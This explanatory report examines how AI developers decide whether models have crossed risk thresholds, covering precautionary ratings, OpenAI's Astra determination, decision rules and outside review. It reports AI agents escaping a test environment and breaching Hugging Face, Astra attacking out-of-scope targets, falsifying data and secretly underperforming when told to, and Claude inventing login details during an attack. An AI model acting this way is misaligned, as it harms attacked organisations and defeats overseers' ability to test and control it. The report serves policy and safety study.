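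Some delay in detecting faster progress is unavoidable. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year and individual models' scores typically vary by 2 points around the trend. If the pace doubles, the gap between the scores and the old trend grows by 1.25 points a month, so it takes just over three months to reach 4 points and be distinguishable from the noise. By then the company has made more than six months of normal progress, and it may still need several more models to rule out a one-off jump.

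Outsiders wait longer for evidence of acceleration because they see only released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only the public models, one could still have argued that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed.

Anthropic can shorten the delay because its rule applies when it expects a doubling as well as when it observes one. Acting on forecasts leads to more false alarms, and the company has to decide which forecast to believe. OpenAI's threshold requires a fivefold speed-up to last for several months, which reduces false alarms but could allow more than a year's worth of progress before the threshold is met.

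### What reports of misuse can show

Developers can also observe some of the harm that people cause with their models. Several publish threat reports describing misuse they have found and stopped. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude carried out most of the operation, people made a few key decisions, and the attackers got into a few of the targets. Claude also sometimes invented login details or claimed to have found secret information that was actually public.

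Reports like this are strong evidence that an attack is possible, because the attackers had to get past real defences. They also show where a model fails in practice, which a controlled test may not. If a developer's risk model assumes that attackers always need an expert at some step, one well-documented case without an expert disproves that assumption.

The misuse cases that developers publish are much weaker evidence of how much misuse there is. A developer can look for suspicious accounts on its own service, but if someone downloads a model's weights and runs them privately, the developer has no record of it. It may see a request for malicious code and never learn whether anyone used the code. It also chooses which cases to publish. Even a complete record of one company's cases wouldn't show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

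Changes in the number of reported cases are also hard to interpret. Suppose a company finds 20 cases in a year when it detects 10 percent of misuse, and 40 the next year, after better monitoring raises the share to 25 percent. Reported cases have doubled, but actual misuse has fallen from 200 cases to 160. Similarly, a company may report more cases than its rivals only because it monitors more closely.

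For common crimes such as fraud and ransomware, these problems are manageable. There are enough victims for police, insurers and researchers to notice a change, and a developer can tighten its safeguards after the first attacks. A threshold for catastrophic harm can't depend on waiting to observe harm, because the first clear observation might be the catastrophe. If the attackers used a model with downloadable weights, its developer couldn't withdraw it afterwards.

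A few years without a catastrophic attack do not show that the risk is low. By the rule of three, three such years are compatible with a true rate of up to about one attack a year. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without an attack. The models, safeguards and attackers would also have to stay the same throughout, but developers now replace their leading models within months.

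### Early warnings and near misses

Deaths from an attack are a lagging indicator, because they appear after the danger has become real. A leading indicator changes while there is still time to respond. For biological weapons, it might be the number of users who get past a model's safeguards and ask for help with a late stage of production. A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but was stopped or failed. OpenAI decided to rewrite its framework after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so companies do sometimes respond before a catastrophe.

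Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters. In the invented example from the discussion of risk models, attackers make 20 attempts a year. On average, two reach the last stage, where 1.8 fail and 0.2 succeed. An investigator would therefore see nine of these failures for every successful attack, and could learn from them which defences had worked.

The number of near misses can also mislead. If two attempts a year reach the last stage and a new model raises the chance of success there from 10 to 30 percent, near misses fall from 1.8 to 1.4 a year while successful attacks triple to 0.6. Anyone counting only near misses would see an improvement. It is better to count every attempt that reaches the last stage and record how each one ended. An increase in these attempts is a warning even if all of them fail.

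Companies need people to report these events, but staff may keep quiet if they expect punishment or embarrassment. US aviation has dealt with this since 1976 by having pilots and air traffic controllers send confidential reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. An equivalent for AI would need to include dangerous actions by the models themselves during internal use, which customers wouldn't see.

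For research speed, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures could change before the pace of progress does. Google's 88 percent figure would be useful to track. If the share of code changes that need human help fell quickly while oversight stayed the same, the company would have reason to act even if its capability index showed nothing unusual. But the share could also fall because staff had stopped checking the work carefully.

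Pretraining loss is an early indicator too, since a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins and use it to forecast the model's strength. Pachocki proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants legislation to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement.

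A limit on loss alone would be easy to get around. Developers would have an incentive to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the wait to find better training methods. A limit that also covered measured capabilities and the share of research done by AI would be harder to get around. Developers would still have to commit in advance to what they will do when the indicators disagree, as loss and capability scores did for GPT-4o and o3.

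## How companies have decided that a threshold was crossed

A determination is a developer's formal decision that a model has or has not crossed a threshold. Several determinations since 2025 have led to stronger safeguards, but usually the company had concluded only that it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The main exception is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 that its Astra model was Critical for cybersecurity.

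### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. The relevant threshold was significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for people with a basic technical education. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some stand-in tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. In the planning trial described earlier, its measured uplift was within the range Anthropic considered acceptable, but close to the limit.

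Anthropic hadn't decided whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and its policy didn't require it to. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the higher safeguards applied to a model unless the company had found it to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic assessed at the same time, improved less and didn't come near the threshold.

Anthropic started preparing after Sonnet 3.7, when it saw that the next models might come close to the threshold. It expected to spend time fixing the protections and wanted them working before it needed them. This also made it easier to be cautious, because the company had already done much of the work by the time it had to decide.

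The new classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, a narrower range than the threshold. To protect the weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. These limits make a large model slow to copy, which gives the company more time to notice a theft. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In February 2026 it reported that it was still improving the protections and that their cost had been reasonable.

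A critical article, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, points out that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3, but its May 2025 policy didn't publicly define it. Anthropic could reply that it never determined that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold, and that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4. That reply is consistent with the promise's wording, but a weakness of precautionary ratings is that a company can adopt a level's safeguards without accepting the other obligations that come with reaching it.

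### OpenAI's High rating for biology

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent met the High threshold, which is giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats, but rated it High as a precaution and applied the matching safeguards. The previous month, as its models approached the threshold, the company had set out plans for more testing and stronger security, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

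More than a year later, the rating was still precautionary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of laboratory knowledge, with cut-offs based on how well human experts did:

| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
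| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the cut-off on three of the four tests. The result on the third test depends entirely on how OpenAI treats refusals. It counts them as correct answers because a model that refuses may know the answer. This is cautious, but a model made safer by refusing more questions can score as more dangerous, and one that refused every question would score 100 percent. SecureBio, the nonprofit that supplied the virology questions, leaves refusals out, and scored a pre-release version of Astra at 57.8 percent on its virology test. OpenAI could avoid the problem by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse, as it did for some of its tests for the Critical level.

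OpenAI may drop two of the four tests because models now do too well on them, and says that laboratory studies could still change the rating. It was more confident that Astra was below the Critical level, which concerns helping experts create new threats. Astra scored below the cut-off on all four tests OpenAI now uses for that level. On one, predicting how mutations affect a protein, it scored 0.40 against a cut-off of 0.60. But OpenAI says these cut-offs are difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The evidence against a Critical rating is therefore no more reliable than these preliminary judgements about where the danger starts.

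### An early warning at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. At the time, a model reached the critical level if it could help significantly with high-impact attacks, cutting their cost or the resources they needed by a factor of ten or more. DeepMind concluded that the model hadn't reached that level but that a later version might within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

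An alert gives outsiders some notice before a model crosses a threshold, and Anthropic did this less formally when it commented on Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic and DeepMind handled doubt about whether a model had crossed differently. Anthropic's 2025 rule required the higher safeguards for a model close to a threshold until the company could show that the model was far enough below it, whereas DeepMind treated its model as below the critical level and used the time to prepare.

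### Anthropic's judgements on automated research

Anthropic was less cautious about automated research than about biology. Until February 2026, its lowest threshold in this area was the ability to do the work of an entry-level remote researcher. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 that month, the model did so well on most of the automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out this ability, so it relied partly on a staff survey. None of the 16 people surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

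METR found flaws in the staff survey for Anthropic's February risk report, and the choice of respondents is another problem. Anthropic's staff know the models well, but they may share the same blind spots, and they work for a company that would have to act on a positive answer.

The threshold that Anthropic kept requires the pace of progress to double, and in August the company judged that AI had sped up its research by less than that. The later estimate from its capability index was also just short of double. Treating the interval around that estimate (1.5 to 2.8) as a rough probability distribution gives a 35 to 60 percent chance that the true figure exceeds 2.

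That much doubt would have been enough for Anthropic to add safeguards to Opus 4. But the research threshold applies only once Anthropic observes or expects a doubling, so doubt makes Anthropic less likely to decide that the threshold was crossed. This difference matters less because Anthropic's plan for this threshold consists mainly of security research, better records and published reports.

### The Hugging Face incident

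In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. An unreleased research prototype led the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity, also took part, but Astra did not.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates of the attack and of OpenAI's response. The main activity began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked it whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day. It has since acknowledged that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

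OpenAI wasn't monitoring the prototype. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal use of its leading models and on its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Because OpenAI chose what to monitor based on estimated risk, underestimating the prototype also made the company less likely to check that estimate.

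OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, but it hadn't applied them during testing. At the High level, its framework required safeguards against misuse only before external release. A threshold that mainly controls release gives little protection against what a model does while the company is still assessing it.

### Astra's Critical rating

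Astra was a separate case, although the two overlapped in time. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announces that it can't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet stricter security rules |
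| 18 August | Reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts the large run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | Determines that Astra is Critical, and that its safeguards are good enough for release |
| 3 September | Releases Astra |

The first announcement came the morning after OpenAI reached its conclusion. OpenAI based the conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, and said testing was continuing. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training.

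Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported prematurely on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk. The company said that day only that Astra might. Fortune also described the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped parts of its development over safety. The pause followed the Hugging Face incident and wasn't a response to Astra's rating.

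The framework required a halt to development for a Critical model. OpenAI restarted its large run four days before it made the determination, and it announced the rating and the adequacy of the safeguards on the same day. A halt that began with the formal rating would have ended as soon as it started. OpenAI did slow down before its rules clearly required it to, as one would want from a cautious company. But it also chose the date of the determination, and a company that can choose the date can wait until its safeguards are ready.

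The strongest evidence for the rating came from tests on real software, in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra had source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. It found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

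The benchmark results were less conclusive. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of them were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws.

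The published evidence fits the second half of each condition better than the first. Astra clearly worked without human help, but two successful attacks on well-defended products are not obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI doesn't say which of the two conditions it relied on, and it may have had more evidence that it withheld for security reasons. On the public evidence, the rating was reasonable and leaned towards caution.

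OpenAI then had to decide whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to bypass its cyber restrictions, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI added monitoring that can stop a task and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Four private companies tried to bypass the safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass. OpenAI found new methods in its own searches and then tried to block them.

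### What outside testers found

Only one outside organisation, Irregular, tested Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. The success rate on hard challenges rose from 17 to 39 percent. Astra also found unknown flaws in widely used databases and mobile devices, and completed nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once.

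But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the most difficult group. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's results, since both conditions for a Critical rating refer to hardened systems. The testers may have chosen different targets, meant different things by "hardened", or given the model different amounts of help. For example, Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet and switched off one of the browser's main protections in its browser test. Zero out of seven is also weak evidence of inability, because a model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6 percent of the time.

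Other testers looked at whether Astra would misuse its abilities. In an OpenAI test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to reach forbidden systems in 56 percent of runs and Astra never did. But in a simulation run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside the task's scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The institute couldn't tell how much Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation had affected its behaviour.

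Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo warned against drawing strong conclusions from such low rates, because it had only three days for testing and Astra often recognized that it was being tested.

A finding that a model is below a threshold also depends on the model performing as well as it can in testing. OpenAI found that Astra could secretly underperform when told to, and that the company's monitors probably could not catch this reliably. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra held back on its own. It concluded that Astra was below the High threshold for AI self-improvement, partly because the model scored 78 percent on a set of real research bugs. If models begin hiding their abilities on their own, a company could reach the same conclusion about a model that had crossed the threshold.

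### Reasons not to declare a crossing

A company that declares a crossing loses money and time. OpenAI reports delays to its research and estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. Safeguards also sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate security work. A rival that doesn't declare a crossing avoids these problems, at least for a while.

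OpenAI decided to slow down while it and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. A few days earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. OpenAI's decision is some evidence that a framework can lead a company to act against its short-term interests, although the Hugging Face incident had already made inaction embarrassing.

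Companies also have incentives to declare that a threshold was crossed. Security customers can infer from a Critical rating that a model is extremely good at finding flaws, and a company that declares one openly may gain trust. These incentives are stronger when the company has safeguards ready and can release the model within days, and much weaker when the required response is a long halt or a level of security that the company can't reach.

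The public record can't show how often companies avoid declaring a crossing because of the burdens it would bring. It contains the crossings that companies declared and some cases where they chose to explain why a threshold had not been crossed. A company that stopped testing early, used a lenient cut-off or settled a close case in its own favour would leave little public evidence of having done so.

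### A decision rule

Companies need a way to decide while the evidence is still uncertain. Suppose a missed crossing would cost L, the extra harm that safeguards would have prevented, and a false alarm would cost C, the expense of safeguards that the model didn't need. If p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, the expected costs are:

ignoring the possible crossing: p × L

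treating the threshold as crossed: (1 − p) × C

The company should treat the threshold as crossed when the first is larger than the second, which happens when:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

| Cost of a missed crossing compared with a false alarm | Treat the threshold as crossed when its probability is above |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 2 times | 33% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 20 times | 5% |
| 100 times | 1% |

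If L is 20 times C, a company should add safeguards even if it thinks there is a 90 percent chance the model is below the threshold. This is the reasoning behind "cannot rule out", and it doesn't require the company to believe its model is dangerous.

The rule also shows how good a test has to be. In this invented example, a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has crossed. Its test gives a clean result for 70 percent of models that haven't crossed and, wrongly, for 10 percent of those that have. After a clean result, the probability of a crossing is:

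(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 3.4 percent

If the test misses 10 percent of dangerous models, the probability that a model is dangerous after a clean result is below 5 percent, so the company can manage without the extra safeguards. If the test misses 20 percent, that probability is 6.7 percent, and the company should add the safeguards despite the clean result. If a model might be hiding its abilities, the miss rate is higher and harder to estimate.

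Each possible response needs its own calculation. If halting development cost ten times as much as adding safeguards and prevented the same harm, L would be twice the cost of a halt, and the company should halt only if the probability of a crossing was above 33 percent. It therefore makes sense to add monitoring at the first sign of a crossing and keep more expensive steps for stronger evidence. OpenAI did roughly this in August when it paused only the Astra work that didn't meet its new security rules.

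The company and the public would also put different numbers into the formula, because the company bears most of the cost of false alarms while other people suffer most of the harm from a missed crossing. If the full loss from a missed crossing is 20 times C but the company would bear only a tenth of it, the company's own cut-off is 33 percent instead of 5 percent, so it could follow the rule honestly and still act far too late for everyone else.

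Nobody knows L or C precisely, and for a catastrophe L could be thousands of times larger than C. If L is 1,000 times C, the cut-off is 0.1 percent, and no current test could establish a probability that low. The rule then amounts to putting the safeguards on every highly capable model. That is reasonable for safeguards that impose little burden, such as classifiers, but would be hard to justify for a halt to all development.

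### The zone of ambiguity

Precaution can make a threshold less informative to outsiders. Suppose a company adds safeguards whenever it thinks the probability that a model has crossed the threshold is above 5 percent. If the models it flags have a 20 percent chance on average, about four out of five of them haven't crossed it. A government that sees the safeguards learns only that the company was unsure. If a company announces safeguards several times and no harm follows, people may stop paying attention.

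Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered the "zone of ambiguity" described earlier, where the company could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. Anthropic could still add safeguards because of its own doubts, but it found that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

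The difficulty of ruling out that a model had crossed a threshold mattered more for the higher safety levels, whose safeguards a single company might be unable to provide. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Governments are unlikely to offer that help just because a company can't rule out that its model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose and rewrote its policy.

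Companies can best answer the objection by separating what they do from what they believe. A company can add safeguards at a 5 percent probability and also publish that estimate, with the evidence that would raise or lower it. OpenAI partly did this with Astra, since readers could tell from the change from "cannot rule out" in August to "meets" in September that the evidence had become stronger. OpenAI's biology rating is less useful, because ChatGPT agent and Astra have the same precautionary label despite more than a year of progress between them.

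Outsiders don't have to wait for proof either. A government could apply the same decision rule with its own estimates of the consequences, and since it represents the people who would be harmed, it should often act at a lower probability than the company would. It would still need the company's probability estimate and some reason to trust it. It would also help if companies set a deadline for confirming or withdrawing a precautionary rating. Neither Anthropic, when it released Opus 4, nor OpenAI, in Astra's system card, set one for its precautionary biology rating.

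## Who can check the decision

Outsiders can check the decision at three levels. They may be able to read what the company claimed, repeat the measurement behind the claim, or work out for themselves whether the model crossed the threshold. People call any of these verification, but a company can publish every score without giving outsiders a way to check that the scores are right.

| Grade | What an outsider can do | What it takes |
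|---|---|---|
| Visible claim | Compare the company's decision with its threshold | A cut-off fixed before testing, a dated decision, published results and a note of anything left out |
| Repeatable measurement | Run the same test and see whether the score is similar | Recorded prompts, tools, budgets and marking rules; the same version of the model; unseen tasks of the same kind |
| Independent determination | Decide whether the model crossed the threshold, and disagree in public | Unredacted reports, raw results, staff to question, freedom to choose other tests, and time |

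A tester can check a limit on a benchmark score, such as xAI's, almost entirely by repeating the measurement. Outcome-based thresholds are harder to check. A tester could reproduce every score in a Meta report and still be unable to judge whether the model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, because that depends on Meta's reasoning about what the scores mean. Company decisions also increasingly rely on judgement. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

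### What outsiders can see and repeat

Meta's preparedness reports give scores, confidence intervals and a rating for each kind of risk, so readers can see fairly clearly what Meta is claiming. Outsiders can also repeat some of the measurements, since Cybench is public. But most of them can test only the released model, whose refusals may lower its score. They also can't fully reconstruct how Meta got from one completed network attack to a rating of high.

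Some thresholds are partly secret. When the Future of Life Institute compared companies' 2025 frameworks, it noted that Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons capabilities that concerned it and shared the list only with selected organisations. It also found no clear mapping from Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds to particular tests. Without such a mapping, an outsider who repeats a test can't tell how much weight to give the result.

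For several years, government institutes and independent evaluators have tested models before release, mostly by agreement with the developer. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes work on older models with the US and UK institutes, METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI reported their findings "where possible and relevant", so the company decides what readers see.

Testers don't need a developer's permission if they can download the model's weights. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Future of Life Institute could find no published safety framework from DeepSeek at the time. Outsiders could test its models but had no published company threshold to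 compare the results with.

### Anthropic's rules on outside review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises a Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the report is significantly redacted and the company has decided that a model in it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, which Williams and Freund call a very high bar. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

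This rule fails when a check would be most useful. If Anthropic wrongly decides that a model is below the threshold, it doesn't have to show outsiders the evidence that would expose the mistake. Its leaders, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that oversees the company) also decide whether the redactions are significant. However, at least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object, and since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review of any report. The Trust must also approve the reviewers.

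The terms of a full review are fairly strong. Reviewers get the report, with only legally necessary redactions, within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise criticise the report, the redactions and the company's conduct. However, they can't overrule Anthropic's decision. The yearly compliance review covers only procedure, so it could confirm that Anthropic had followed every step even if its conclusions were wrong.

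Anthropic has allowed more review than its policy requires. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage, it received the internal evidence that Anthropic had used to rule out a higher autonomy threshold for Claude Opus 4. METR also asked the company to confirm several assumptions that its assessment depended on, but could not publish the answers at the time.

These reviews have found weak evidence but have not overturned a conclusion. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against its intentions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. But it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis, and thought the model's ability to recognise tests might have made the alignment results less reliable. In its later review of the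 February report on automated research, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone.

In both cases, METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for some time without any sign of the dangers in question. A regulator deciding before release wouldn't have that evidence. Public use is also much more likely to reveal common failures than rare catastrophes.

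### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to get the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. A tester who sees only the finished model also can't check how the company responds to warnings or whether it monitors all internal uses of the model.

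In September 2026, several companies promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work under these terms and would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

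Redactions can leave the public able to verify much less than the evaluator can. In METR's autumn study of research speed at Anthropic, METR could form its own view, but readers of the redacted report mainly have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is still an improvement, because METR has less to lose from an unfavorable result.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes some of the terms. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

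Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

These assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. They don't cover whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons, so OpenAI's precautionary High rating for biology remains its own judgement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. This approach could be extended to such ratings, because "this model is below the threshold" is a specific safety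 claim.

Full access doesn't guarantee that the company has been honest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which the paper considers the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next level, they see more confidential information and assess the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Any independent determination today therefore assumes that the company hasn't hidden something important.

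### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow its own framework, which must explain how it sets thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. The law leaves the thresholds, and the evidence needed to apply them, to the developer.

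*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, defends this approach, arguing that companies have much of the expertise and that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could entrench bad policies. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose their evidence, while government bodies have powers to verify their claims. The law should also produce evidence for better rules later. But much depends on decisions California still has to make, such as how detailed a framework must be, and the state needs more capacity to evaluate models.

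*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general.

The attorney general can challenge a determination only indirectly. A developer may have to pay up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that honestly decided a close case in its own favour would probably avoid a penalty. The law gives companies a reason to keep their thresholds vague, because breaches of vague thresholds are harder to prove.

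The law may not cover some important models. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that the Carnegie Endowment says would have excluded DeepSeek's latest models in 2025. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 also took fewer operations, so they may fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model, depending on how the company counts operations. From 2027, a state agency will report each year on whether the definition needs to change.

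New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model, and Singer and colleagues report that Illinois has adopted one too. The New York law also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, but the law relies on thresholds that the developers write.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the EU's code of practice requires signatories to set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, explain how these guide their decisions and justify why the approach ensures safety. They must also leave a margin for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail. None of the 2025 frameworks in the institute's comparison fully matched this description. Most described harms or capabilities without a measurable cut-off, while xAI's framework had measurable cut-offs but didn't tie them to any threat scenario.

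Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the EU's AI Act applies to them either way. Under the Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if the risk is serious enough, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Of these jurisdictions, only the EU clearly has a regulator that can reach its own determination and act on it. The Commission will need testers as skilled as the companies' own to use that power well.

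Laws that focus on released models also miss some of the danger. OpenAI's framework for legal compliance covers its externally deployed models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, for risks from circumventing oversight. It is unclear how much of the framework would have applied to the unreleased prototype that attacked Hugging Face. State attorneys general have another way to question OpenAI about that incident. They secured commitments from the company about this type of safety decision, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors its restructuring. These commitments bind only OpenAI.

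### Safety cases and shared warning signs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that governments could use such arguments to assess whether companies comply with future regulation. A good safety case makes it easier for an independent reviewer to reach a decision because it breaks a large judgement into claims that the reviewer can examine separately.

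The argument that a model is below a cyber threshold might, for example, depend on five claims: the tests cover the main kinds of attack, the testers got the model's best performance, the model didn't hold back, its scores are below the cut-off, and nobody will give it much better tools before the next assessment. If a reviewer is 95 percent sure of each, and the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is:

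0.95⁵ = 77 percent

To be 95 percent sure of the whole argument, the reviewer would have to be about 99 percent sure of each claim. A report can therefore look convincing on every page and still provide too little assurance overall. If a claim is false, the company hasn't shown that the model is safe, although the model may still be safe.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says it believes developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

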